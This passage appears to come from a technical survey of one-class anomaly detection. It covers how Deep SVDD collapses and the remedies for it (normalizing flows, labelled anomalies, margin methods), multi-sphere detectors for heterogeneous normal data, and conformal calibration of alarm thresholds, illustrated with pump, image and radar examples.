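Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of this expression over the training data. The first term then becomes the mean squared distance of Deep SVDD, and −ln D replaces weight decay.

The term −ln D blocks collapse because it grows without limit as the network shrinks its outputs. Take the readings 1, 2 and 3, and a flow that maps their mean to the centre and multiplies all differences by w. The loss is (2/3)w² − ln w:

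| w | Mean squared distance | Loss including −ln D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 4.61 |

Deep SVDD's distance term alone would favour the smallest w, but the full loss is lowest at about 0.87. Invertibility also helps prevent collapse, because two different inputs can never share an output, so the flow cannot drop a feature entirely. Because D is constant, a larger distance score always corresponds to a lower density under the flow, although the learned density itself may be wrong.

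One way to build such a flow is to split the features into two parts, leave the first unchanged, and add a function of the first to the second. This step preserves volume, and subtracting the same function reverses it. Further invertible linear layers then set the overall value of D.

Normalizing flows have two drawbacks that Deep SVDD does not. They need as many outputs as inputs, so they cannot compress an image into a short vector. The −ln D term can also cause the opposite of collapse. In the pump example, the sum of the pump flows never varies in training, so a normalizing flow can stretch that direction indefinitely, raising D without increasing any training distance. Abu Zaid and colleagues add a penalty to discourage extreme values of D. They also tried compressing images with an encoder first, but then the normalizing flow's guarantees apply only to the information the encoder keeps.

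The comparison of flows with Deep SVDD used only artificial data, from a mixture of two Gaussians in up to 128 dimensions. Only the uniformly scaling flow's scores still tracked the true density at 128 dimensions. Deep SVDD's scores did not, even though its networks met the restrictions on biases and activations.

In tests on photographs of industrial products, switching a detector called CFlow to a uniformly scaling flow raised its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.908 on one collection and cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.128 to 0.011. For another detector, FastFlow, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.910. Uniformly scaling flows are proven to prevent collapse, but these tests compared them with other flows and do not show whether they detect real anomalies better than Deep SVDD.

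### Labelled anomalies as counterweights

A few known anomalies can also prevent collapse, because a constant network would map them to the centre along with everything else. Tax and Duin had already added negative examples to SVDD in 2004, though only to tighten the boundary. Each normal point xᵢ should lie inside the sphere and each known anomaly xₗ outside it, with slack for violations:

minimise R² + C₁ Σ ξᵢ + C₂ Σ ξₗ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ, ‖xₗ − a‖² ≥ R² − ξₗ and all slacks ≥ 0

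The centre becomes Σ αᵢxᵢ − Σ αₗxₗ, so it moves towards normal points and away from anomalies. Suppose the normal points are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest circle around them has centre (0, 0) and radius 2, and it also contains a known anomaly at (0, −1.5). With high slack penalties, adding this anomaly moves the centre up to (0, 0.58) and increases the radius to 2.08, which places the anomaly on the boundary. The new circle also extends further upwards, so it contains a different anomaly at (0, 2.5) that the first circle rejected.

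Deep SAD, which *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* introduced, does the same for Deep SVDD. With N unlabelled examples xᵢ and m labelled ones x̃ⱼ, it minimises:

(1/(N + m)) [Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − a‖² + η Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − a‖²)^yⱼ] + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

The label yⱼ is +1 for a known normal example and −1 for a known anomaly, so an anomaly contributes the inverse of its squared distance. The inverse is 100 when the squared distance is 0.01, 1 when it is 1, and 0.1 when it is 10. Training therefore pushes anomalies near the centre strongly outwards, and the push weakens with distance. The setting η controls the influence of the labelled examples, and η = 1 worked well in the paper's tests. Without labelled examples, the formula reduces to the mean-distance objective.

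Simpler penalties worked less well. Subtracting the squared distances of anomalies from the centre gives a loss with no lower bound, and training diverged. A hinge loss, which penalises anomalies only within a set distance of the centre, was hard to optimise and gave poorer results.

The inverse distance makes the loss extremely large under total collapse, but it does not rule out partial collapse. If all the labelled anomalies are leaks, the network that adds the two flows still achieves a low loss while ignoring the temperature.

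### Margin methods of 2026

Yang and colleagues' method, published in March 2026, uses two concentric spheres. Normal examples should lie within a squared distance of R² from the centre, and labelled anomalies beyond R² + ρ². Training minimises R² − νρ² plus penalties for violations, so a wider gap between the spheres lowers the objective. If the network maps every input to the centre, the penalties on the anomalies outweigh any gain from a larger ρ, and the objective cannot fall below zero. A network that keeps normal examples at the centre and moves anomalies to a squared distance of 1 reaches −ν, apart from weight decay, so collapse is no longer the best solution.

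Yang and colleagues also stress that their threshold lies between the two spheres, so it stays above zero even if the inner radius is zero. This helps when the network maps all normal inputs to the centre and anomalies elsewhere. If it maps every input to the same point, no threshold can separate them, so preventing this collapse depends on the labelled anomalies.

The last layer of Yang and colleagues' network sets the centre and radius. With weights w and a bias b, the centre is −w/2 and the squared radius is 1 − b. Ruff and colleagues warned against a trainable centre, but Yang and colleagues fix its length at 1, so it cannot move to the origin.

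Their comparison with Deep SVDD needs some caution because they trained on 10% of the abnormal data, while Deep SVDD trained on none. For CIFAR-10, that 10% is about 4,500 images, almost as many as the 5,000 normal ones. When they added the parts of their method to Deep SVDD one at a time, the labelled anomalies alone gave a clear improvement. The margin and the trainable centre and radius each improved the results further.

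In DLM-SVDD, the July 2026 method of Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo, each network update pulls normal images inside an inner margin of the current kernel boundary and pushes labelled anomalies beyond an outer margin. If the network gave every image the same features, its loss would be at least 2 ln 2 (about 1.39), whereas separating the two groups beyond their margins gives a lower loss. The kernel boundary alone would not prevent collapse, because a constant network could satisfy the part of the loss for normal images.

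Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo tried adapting the boundary to the network by re-estimating the kernel width in every epoch, but the validation results became increasingly unstable because the width and the features kept adjusting to each other. They got better results by estimating the width once from the pretrained features.

On CIFAR-10, with one labelled anomaly for every ten normal images, Deep SAD reached an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.977 for DLM-SVDD. Mean-Shifted Contrastive learning came close to DLM-SVDD's result without any labelled anomalies, so a user with a good pretrained network may not need labels to avoid collapse.

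### When later anomalies differ from the labelled ones

For both 2026 methods, the training anomalies came from the same classes as the test anomalies, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would detect a new kind of fault.

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* describes a harder test, in which the labelled anomalies come from one class and eight other classes appear only at test time. An ordinary classifier performed poorly on the new classes when it had few labels. Deep SAD did better, especially on CIFAR-10, and it improved as the labelled anomalies came from more classes.

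Chong and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. Labelled examples from a single anomaly class raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.809, averaged over all choices of normal and anomaly class. They also trained on labelled images with strokes and tested on images cut into four blocks and rearranged. The labels raised the AUROC from 0.656 to 0.867 on the VOC2012 photographs and from 0.690 to 0.828 on the WikiArt paintings. These results suggest that labels can help detect anomalies of a different kind from the labelled ones. However, strokes and rearranged blocks both create abrupt edges, so the network may have learned a feature that detects both. A leak and an overheated bearing might not share such a feature.

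An engineer who has examples of several types of fault can measure this effect by leaving each type out of training in turn and testing the detector on it. If the detector misses faults that plain SVDD catches, the labels have shifted the boundary in the wrong direction, as in the example of the circle.

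## Target classes made of several groups

A target class is heterogeneous when it consists of several distinct groups. For example, a pump that runs at two speeds has two healthy patterns and may never produce a healthy reading in between. Such classes are common. The log of a general-purpose assistant mixes recipes, tax questions and computer code. In their review, Ruff and colleagues note that healthy people in medical data often differ from one another at least as much as they differ from patients.

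Suppose the healthy readings form two equal groups centred on −5 and +5, each extending 1 to either side. The smallest interval that holds both runs from −6 to 6, with centre 0 and radius 6. A reading of 0 is in the middle of the empty gap, yet its anomaly score is 0, the lowest possible, while the healthy readings score between 16 and 36. If every anomaly fell in the gap, each would score lower than every healthy reading, and the AUROC would be 0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

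Slack does not help, because the centre stays at 0 by symmetry and the radius cannot fall below 4 for any ν below 1. A smaller radius would leave every training reading outside.

In *Deterministic Annealing Multi-sphere Support Vector Data Description*, Le, Tran and colleagues attribute the problem to an assumption that the target class comes from a single distribution. More precisely, SVDD assumes that the class fills a ball in the feature space, and a kernel can make this true of two separate groups.

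### How narrow the kernel has to be

Take one training reading at −5 and one at +5, with no slack. By symmetry each has a weight of ½. With a Gaussian kernel of width s, the weighted similarity at 5, which sets the cut-off, is ½(1 + exp(−100/s²)). At the midpoint it is exp(−25/s²). The detector rejects the midpoint if

exp(−25/s²) < ½(1 + exp(−100/s²))

With q = exp(−25/s²), this becomes q⁴ − 2q + 1 > 0, which factors into (q − 1)(q³ + q² + q − 1) > 0. Since q is less than 1, the first factor is negative, so the second must be negative too, which requires q < 0.544. The width s must therefore be below 5/√0.609, or about 6.4, which is 0.64 times the distance between the two readings.

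| Width s | Similarity at 0 | Cut-off | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.509 | −5 to −4.6 and 4.6 to 5 |
| 6 | 0.499 | 0.531 | −5 to −2.9 and 2.9 to 5 |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.565 | −5 to 5 |

A width just under the limit rejects the midpoint but still accepts much of the gap. With the full groups, the outermost readings at −6 and 6 determine the sphere, and the limit rises to about 7.7. Testing on healthy readings cannot show that a width is too large, because none of them fall in the gap. Testing on the artificial outliers of Tax and Duin can, at least when the data have only a few dimensions.

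A narrow kernel needs more support vectors and more data. By the same calculation, the detector joins two neighbouring readings into one accepted range only if they are less than about 1.6 kernel widths apart. In one dimension, five readings spaced 1.5 widths apart cover a group six widths across. In ten dimensions, a grid with that spacing needs 5¹⁰ readings, or nearly ten million, to cover a group six widths across in every dimension. Real data rarely vary freely in every dimension, so they usually require far fewer readings, but the number still grows quickly as the width shrinks.

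All the groups also have to share one width. Suppose a machine has one setting that always gives a reading of 0, another that always gives 3, and a third whose readings vary widely. The training set contains readings of 20, 24 and 28 from the third setting, and a reading of 22 would be just as healthy. Without slack, the detector rejects 1.5, which no setting produces, only if the width is below about 1.9, and accepts 22 only if the width is above about 2.7, so no single width does both. At s = 2.2, it accepts 1.5 and rejects 22.

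### How ν can discard a small group

If the kernel is wide compared with each group but narrow compared with the gaps, readings in the same group have a similarity near 1 and readings in different groups have a similarity near 0. The SVDD dual then reduces to dividing the weight between the groups to minimize the sum of the squares of their total weights, which gives each group ½ when there are two.

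The cap on each reading's weight can prevent this, because it limits a group with a share ε of the training data to a total weight of ε/ν. For the pump with 1,000 readings at low speed and 20 at full speed, ε is about 0.02, so with ν = 0.05 the full-speed group can have at most 0.39 of the weight, leaving at least 0.61 for the low-speed group. A reading's weighted similarity is roughly the total weight of its own group, so the full-speed readings fall below the cut-off of about 0.61 set by the low-speed group. The detector therefore rejects every full-speed reading, even though it still satisfies the ν-property that at most 5% of the training readings are outside.

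With ν = 0.03, the full-speed group could have up to 0.65 of the weight, so it gets the ½ it needs and the detector accepts it. In general, with k groups of this kind, the detector discards any group whose share of the data is below ν/k. If ν is lowered to save a small group, the detector would also accept 20 identical readings from a loose cable.

### One centre in Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD is less suited than kernel SVDD to target classes made of several groups. A Gaussian kernel keeps distant inputs apart in the feature space regardless of training, whereas minimizing the Deep SVDD objective pulls them together.

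Suppose a pump has two healthy settings. The first gives a flow of 2 and a pressure of 6, and the second gives a flow of 6 and a pressure of 2. A network that adds the two numbers outputs 8 for both settings, so its loss is zero when the centre is at 8. But a burst pipe with a flow of 8 and a pressure of 0 also scores zero. The network maps both groups to the same output by discarding the difference between flow and pressure, which separates them.

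A network that passes both numbers through unchanged keeps this difference. The best centre is then (4, 4), and both healthy settings are at a squared distance of 8 from it. The burst pipe scores 32, so the detector can detect it. A reading of (4, 4) belongs to neither setting but scores zero, as the midpoint did in one dimension.

A better network outputs the absolute difference between flow and pressure, which two ReLU units can compute. This difference is 4 for both settings, 8 for the burst pipe and 0 for the reading (4, 4). With the centre at 4, both faults score 16 and the training loss is again zero. However, the distance term does not favour this network over the one that adds the numbers, and weight decay penalises it more because it needs larger weights to reach the same centre.

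Perera and colleagues argue that good one-class features should be compact, meaning that members of the target class have similar features, and descriptive, meaning that different classes have different features. The mean-distance objective rewards only compactness, and the two properties conflict more when the target class is heterogeneous. Abu Zaid and colleagues count forcing diverse normal data onto a single centre as a form of collapse. This can happen without the network becoming constant.

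Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023) illustrate the other failure, a sphere with empty space inside, in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*. They trained Deep SVDD to map Thyroid, a medical data set, to two dimensions and plotted the result. The circle contained a large area with no normal data, but shrinking it would have left many normal points outside. This single example does not show how often the problem occurs.

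Their alternative trains a network to map the normal data to a simple chosen distribution, such as a uniform one over a ball. A second network is trained to reconstruct the inputs from the first network's output, which discourages the first from discarding the information that separates the groups. This removes the empty space, but inputs from the gap between groups may still land inside the ball. A continuous network maps any path from one group to the other onto an unbroken path, and the training does not prevent that path from running through the ball.

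### Several spheres

The most direct remedy is to fit several spheres and accept any input inside at least one of them. For the groups around −5 and +5, two intervals of radius 1 accept exactly the healthy ranges. Their squared radii sum to 2, compared with 36 for the single interval.

The difficulty is deciding which training points belong to which sphere. ClusterSVDD, the method of Görnitz, Lima and colleagues, in *Support vector data descriptions and k-means clustering*, alternates between two steps. It fits an SVDD to each group and then reassigns every point to the sphere for which its squared distance minus the squared radius is lowest. It repeats this until the assignments stop changing. For k groups, with N_j points in group j, the objective is:

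minimise Σⱼ [Rⱼ² + (1/(νN_j)) Σ ξᵢ], where the inner sum covers the points in group j

When k = 1, this is ordinary SVDD. When ν = 1, every radius is zero and every centre is the mean of its group, so the method becomes k-means clustering.

ClusterSVDD applies ν within each group, which protects small groups. If it separates the readings by pump speed and ν is 0.05, at most one of the 20 full-speed readings can lie outside that group's sphere. The user has to assume that every group contains about the same share of bad readings. If the 20 readings came instead from a loose cable, ClusterSVDD would accept at least 19 of them.

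In *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description*, Blanco, Espejo and colleagues (2025) treat the assignments as yes-or-no variables and solve for the spheres and assignments together. A general-purpose solver can then prove that a solution is optimal, whereas ClusterSVDD starts from a random partition and may stop at a local optimum. Unlike ClusterSVDD, the exact method does not protect small groups, because it uses one penalty C for all the spheres. A sphere with fewer than 1/C points has a radius of zero. For the pump data, Blanco and colleagues' rule of thumb for two spheres and ν = 0.05 makes 1/C about 25, so a separate sphere for the 20 full-speed readings would have a radius of zero.

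The researchers compared the two methods on artificial two-dimensional data. The normal data came from two round groups, and the anomalies were scattered just outside them. Each training set had 100 points, including the anomalies, and the researchers chose the settings by cross-validation. The table gives average AUROCs over five data sets.

| Detector | 5% anomalies | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
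| One plain sphere | 0.362 | 0.483 | 0.535 | 0.426 |
| One sphere, Gaussian kernel | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Two plain spheres, exact | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.907 |
| Three plain spheres, exact | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.962 |
| Two plain spheres, ClusterSVDD | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.855 | 0.697 |
| Three plain spheres, ClusterSVDD | 0.983 | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.788 |
| Four plain spheres, ClusterSVDD | 0.812 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.709 |

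The single plain sphere performed at or below chance, as the example of the gap suggests. Adding a Gaussian kernel fixed most of the problem without a second sphere, so a kernel may be enough for a few well-sampled groups in two dimensions. The exact method beat ClusterSVDD at every noise level, but it is far slower. Blanco and colleagues allowed the solver up to an hour for each training set, and they leave faster methods for larger data sets to future work.

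### Choosing the number of groups

A user cannot choose the number of spheres by minimizing the training loss, because adding spheres never raises it. Suppose one group fills the interval from −1 to 1. A single sphere covering it has a squared radius of 1. Two spheres, each covering half the interval, have squared radii of 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and k equal spheres have a total of 1/k. The loss keeps falling even though the accepted range stays the same. The scores also get worse with two spheres, because the middle of the group lies on the edge of both.

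An unused sphere can also end up centered on an anomaly. Blanco and colleagues prove that if one sphere is unused while some training point has positive slack, moving the sphere onto that point always lowers the loss, because a sphere of radius zero adds nothing to the loss and removes the point's penalty.

An extra sphere can enclose an outlier instead of a real group, as with the readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the 10 came from a loose cable. With C = 1, one sphere has a loss of 25. Two spheres have a loss of 2.25, with one covering 0 to 3 and the other centred on 10. The two-sphere detector therefore accepts the bad reading as its own group and ranks inputs near 10 as more normal than it should. A reading of 10.2 scores 0.04, while a reading of 3.3, barely outside the healthy range, scores 0.99.

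For the kernel version of their method, Blanco and colleagues require every sphere to have at least 1/C points. This prevents a lone outlier from having its own sphere, but a large enough batch of identical errors can still have one.

Görnitz and colleagues let the user choose the number of groups. Blanco and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, which selected three spheres for data with two groups and 15% anomalies. Most users have no labelled anomalies to guide this choice. False alarms on held-out normal data rise when there are too many spheres, because the spheres shrink around individual training points, but these data cannot reveal that there are too few spheres or that one covers an anomaly.

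The best guide to dividing a target class into groups is knowledge of how the data arose. If an engineer records the pump's speed with every reading, she can fit one SVDD per speed and compare each new reading only with the sphere for the current speed. This also catches contextual anomalies, inputs that are normal in one context but not in another. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be anomalous in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. A full-speed vibration pattern from a pump running at low speed is also a contextual anomaly, and a detector that accepts readings inside any sphere would miss it.

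### Clustering before scoring

Without such records, a user can cluster the data and then fit a separate SVDD to each cluster. This is fast, and it lets someone inspect the clusters before training the detector. Adjusting ν cannot show where a cluster came from, but an engineer who looks at a cluster of 20 readings can often tell whether they came from a full-speed test or a loose cable.

However, the clusters may not match the real groups. Suppose the pump's 1,000 low-speed readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and all 20 full-speed readings are at 15. K-means groups readings to minimise the total squared distance from their cluster centres. This total is about 8,300 for the correct grouping. Splitting the low-speed readings at 5 and adding the full-speed readings to the upper half gives about 3,200, so k-means favours the wrong grouping. The upper cluster's sphere then runs from 5 to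 15 and includes the empty range between 10 and 15.

The ClusterSVDD objective handles this case better because, without slack, it depends on each group's extent, not its number of readings. The objective is 25 for the correct grouping and 31.25 for the wrong one. But an alternating method that starts from a random partition may not find the correct grouping.

A detector can also avoid explicit groups by comparing each input with its nearest training examples. In tests by Reiss and colleagues, this worked better than using the distance to a single centre, even though each test had only one normal class, so a single labelled class may contain several groups. However, with nearest neighbours, one bad training example is enough to make similar anomalies look normal.

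### Deep networks with several spheres

In 2020 Ghafoori and Leckie extended Deep SVDD to several spheres in one learned feature space. Their method, deep multi-sphere SVDD (DMSVDD), learns the spheres and the network together and does not require labels for which group each example belongs to.

Other methods use group labels where they exist. *Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023) extends the mean-distance version to telescope data with several known categories of normal object. *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) points out that ordinary Deep SVDD ignores class labels even when the training data include them.

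Yang, Wang and colleagues published the newest method of this kind, IMHD-AD, in September 2026 in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*. It gives each labelled normal class its own sphere and adds two penalties, one for members of the class that fall outside the sphere and one for members of other normal classes that fall inside it. The second penalty stops the network from mapping all the classes to one place. The method requires at least two labelled groups and keeps only the features that separate the known groups from one another, so it may miss a fault that changes some other feature.

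An input's anomaly score is the smallest difference, across all the spheres, between its squared distance to the center and the squared radius. Decisions are easy to explain because the sphere with the smallest difference identifies the class that accepted the input or came closest to accepting it.

Text raises a further difficulty because one document can belong to several themes at once. *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text* (Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2019) introduced context vector data description (CVDD), which therefore does not assign each text to one group. CVDD starts from pretrained word vectors, in which related words are close together. It has several attention mechanisms, each of which weights the words in a text differently and combines the weighted word vectors into one vector for the whole text, so each text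 has several vectors.

For each of these vectors, CVDD learns a matching context vector that serves as the centre of one theme. Training moves the text vectors closer to their context vectors, with the most weight on the contexts that best suit each text. A penalty keeps the context vectors pointing in different directions so that they do not all describe the same theme. After training on unlabelled film reviews, CVDD had separate contexts for positive opinions, negative opinions and the language of cinema. CVDD measures a text's distance from each context separately, so a review can be ordinary in its opinion but unusual in its subject.

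CVDD assumes that the word vectors already capture the meanings that matter, and the user still has to choose the number of contexts. If the training texts include a batch of spam, one of the contexts may come to describe spam, a risk CVDD shares with multi-sphere SVDD.

### Tests with one and several normal classes

Blanco and colleagues also tested plain spheres on three real data sets. In Ionosphere, a set of radar signals, one class was normal. In Iris, measurements of flowers, all three species were normal and the anomalies were artificial. In Segment, descriptions of small regions of outdoor images, three of the seven classes were normal. These are AUROCs averaged over the four shares of anomalies, from 5% to 20%:

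| Data set | Normal classes | One sphere | Three spheres, exact | Three spheres, ClusterSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 1 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.817 |
| Iris | 3 | 0.594 | 0.899 | 0.843 |
| Segment | 3 | 0.849 | 0.964 | 0.706 |

The exact method improved most with extra spheres where there were three normal classes, but it also improved on Ionosphere, which has only one. On Segment, ClusterSVDD did much worse with three spheres than with one, so a poor assignment of points to spheres can do more harm than having too few spheres. The three data sets differ in many other ways, so the number of classes may not fully explain these results.

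Yang and colleagues tested deep detectors with two and three normal classes and treated the remaining classes as anomalies. They used five combinations of normal classes in each setting. Averaging their results over the combinations gives these AUROCs:

| Data set | Normal classes | Deep SVDD | DMSVDD | IMHD-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.968 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 0.831 | 0.854 | 0.964 |
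| Clothing pictures | 2 | 0.846 | 0.805 | 0.967 |
| Clothing pictures | 3 | 0.731 | 0.812 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2 | 0.521 | 0.698 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 0.572 | 0.710 | 0.892 |

In earlier tests with a single normal class, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.948 on the digits, 0.903 on the clothing and 0.648 on the photographs. Its AUROC on the digits and clothing therefore falls steadily as classes are added. The comparison is rough because the networks and the choice of classes differed.

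DMSVDD is the fairest comparison with Deep SVDD, since neither uses class labels. It did better in 23 of the 30 combinations, with the largest gains on the photographs. With two normal classes of digits or clothing, it was no better on average. IMHD-AD was ahead in 28 of the 30 combinations, but part of its advantage probably comes from its use of class labels, because learning to tell aeroplanes from birds also helps with recognising other things. The paper lists only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

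Yang and colleagues' performance measure may also exaggerate the weakness of a single sphere. They computed an AUROC for each normal class against "the rest" and averaged the results. If the rest includes the other normal classes, a detector has to tell the normal classes apart, which it cannot do with a single score. With classes of equal size, even a perfect single-sphere anomaly detector would reach only 0.944 with two normal classes and 0.889 with three. Deep SVDD exceeded 0.944 on two pairs of digits, so the researchers may have scored it differently. If they did not, part of its decline from two classes to three comes from the measure.

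Even when each normal group has its own sphere, a network can still map anomalies into the spheres. In another test, Yang and colleagues trained IMHD-AD on four artificial normal groups in two dimensions and tested it on an arc-shaped group of anomalies near one of them. A linear network kept the anomalies largely separate. A deeper network shrank the average radius from 0.644 to 0.289 and classified 97% of the normal inputs correctly, but it mapped many anomalies towards the spheres, and its AUROC for detecting them was only 0.578. Accuracy on the known groups is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will recognise new kinds of input.

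A single centre can still work well with good features. In the DINOv2 tests, all ten CIFAR-10 classes counted as normal, and the distance to one mean after whitening separated them well from CIFAR-100. Whitening helps because it shrinks distances along the directions in which the normal groups differ. Suppose two groups are centred on (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Before whitening, an anomaly at (0, 5) has a squared distance of 25 from the overall mean, the same as the centre of either group. After whitening, the anomaly still scores 25, but the group centres score only 0.96. An anomaly at (0, 0) scores zero in both cases, so whitening helps only with anomalies that differ from the normal data in a direction in which the normal groups do not differ from each other.

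## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

An anomaly score ranks inputs, but a monitoring system also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. In *Audio-based Anomaly Detection in Industrial Machines*, Kilickaya, Ahishali and colleagues (2024) trained Deep SVDD on recordings of healthy pumps, fans, valves and slide rails. The average AUROC was 0.84 with the least background noise and 0.69 with the most, but a factory would still have to choose the score at which to stop a pump.

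A detector that ranks inputs better can still perform worse once a threshold is set. *Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measures alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught and has a maximum of 1. On Cardio, a medical data set, soft-boundary Deep SVDD with its own radius as the threshold had an AUROC of 0.724 and an F1 of 0.241. A mean-distance version ranked the data better, with an AUROC of 0.820, but its F1 was 0.088.

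The mean-distance version set its threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups to minimise the variation within each group. Most of its alarms were correct, but it missed most of the anomalies. The researchers suspect that a few anomalies with extreme scores pulled the threshold far too high. The comparison somewhat favours the soft boundary, because the researchers set ν to the true share of anomalies.

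### Why the radius does not fix the false-alarm rate

Soft-boundary training produces a threshold, the squared radius. The parameter ν caps the share of training points outside the sphere, but not the false-alarm rate on new data, because the network was fitted to the training points. In an extreme case, a network could memorise its training readings and map each one exactly to the centre. The radius would then be zero and no training point would lie outside the sphere, which satisfies the ν-property for any ν. But the detector would flag every new healthy reading that did not map exactly to the centre.

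Contaminated training data can have the opposite effect. If ν is 0.05 and readings from a loose cable make up 3% of the training set and all fall outside the sphere, at most about 2% of the healthy training readings can also fall outside it.

In kernel SVDD, the fraction of training examples that are support vectors bounds the leave-one-out rejection rate. Deep SVDD has no comparable bound, so estimating this rate requires retraining the network for each example left out. The mean-distance objective has no radius, so training with it doesn't produce a threshold.

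### Calibration on held-out data

With either objective, an engineer can set the threshold using m held-out normal readings. She scores these calibration readings with the trained detector and places the threshold so that only a chosen share α of them score above it. Because the detector did not train on these readings, it should score them much like new normal readings.

Conformal detection makes this quantile rule exact by giving each new input a p-value:

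p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (m + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α. Suppose the engineer has 99 calibration readings and chooses α = 0.05, and the five highest calibration scores are 6.1, 6.8, 7.4, 8.0 and 9.5. For a new reading that scores 7.0, three calibration scores are at least as high, so p = 4/100 = 0.04 and the detector flags it. For a reading that scores 6.0, at least five calibration scores are higher, so p is at least 0.06 and the reading passes. In effect, the detector flags any reading that scores above 6.1.

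For a normal input, the probability that p is at most α is no more than α, whatever detector produced the scores. This is because the new reading's score, when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 if there are no ties. The detector flags the reading only if its score is among the top five, which happens with probability 5/100. The added 1 in the formula counts the new reading itself.

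This argument requires the new reading and the calibration readings to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent readings from one unchanging distribution meet this requirement, but readings from a pump that is warming up do not, because later readings tend to be hotter.

With m calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 readings. If all the calibration scores are below 20, a reading that scores 20 and one that scores 20,000 both get this value. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 calibration readings. With fewer, p can't reach 0.001, so the detector never raises an alarm.

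### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to normal inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would also meet the guarantee, but at α = 0.05 would catch about 5% of the anomalies.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that the false-alarm rate for any one set varies around this average. If the scores are continuous, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down. With 99 calibration readings and α = 0.05, about one engineer in twenty would have a false-alarm rate above 9%. With 999 readings, about one in twenty would have a rate above 6.2%. The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(mα), so a lower α needs more calibration data.

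Bates and colleagues also provide a correction that raises p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points and a share of 90%, one version raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.038. Raising an alarm then takes stronger evidence, so the detector misses more anomalies.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of normal input. As with ν, a detector can stay within an overall rate of 5% and still flag every reading from a pump's rare full-speed runs. Calibrating the threshold separately for each speed avoids this, and researchers have tried a similar approach with clusters of requests to language models.

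Anomalies in the calibration set raise the threshold. If five of the 99 readings came from a loose cable and had the five highest scores, any fault scoring below all five would have a p-value of at least 0.06 and pass.

### When anomalies are rare

A detector can raise far too many alarms even when its false-alarm rate exactly matches the target. Suppose it processes a million inputs, of which 0.1% are anomalous, and catches 60% of the anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. It would raise 600 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones.

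| | Inputs | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Normal inputs | 999,000 | 5% | 49,950 |

Only 600 of the 50,550 alarms, about one in 84, are real. If someone spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 1,685 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch the same 600 anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 0.06%.

An operator who processes inputs in batches can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. This is usually done with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For K inputs and a target rate q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/K, then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. The p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set, which can invalidate some statistical tests, but Bates and colleagues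 prove that this procedure still limits the false discovery rate to q on average over calibration sets.

However, the procedure needs a large calibration set. To flag 600 of the million inputs with q = 10%, the 600th p-value must be at most 0.00006. With m calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so m must be at least 16,666. The detector must also score those 600 inputs above almost all normal ones, and catching 60% of out-of-distribution inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate is not evidence that it can.

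### Radar with a fixed false-alarm rate

Radar engineers have long designed detectors around a constant false-alarm rate. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* adapts both kernel SVDD and Deep SVDD to this practice. Both are trained on echoes without a target, which contain only thermal noise and clutter (reflections from things like waves or trees). To set the threshold, the method scores a separate set of target-free echoes and takes the 99th percentile of the scores, for an intended false-alarm rate of 1%. It does this even for kernel SVDD, instead of using the radius as the threshold.

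In simulations with Gaussian clutter, both detectors found more targets than a standard adaptive detector. With less regular clutter plus thermal noise, they outperformed the best classical alternative only when the signal-to-noise ratio was above about 11 decibels (a signal roughly 13 times as strong as the noise). The paper gives 10 to 15 decibels as the usual operating range, so the advantage covers most of it. In this clutter, Deep SVDD was weakest for targets barely moving towards or away from the radar.

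The threshold came from 5,000 simulated echoes. The actual false-alarm rate should usually lie between 0.7% and 1.3% by the Beta formula, as long as the clutter stays the same. The paper does not report the false-alarm rate on new echoes or a test with changed clutter.

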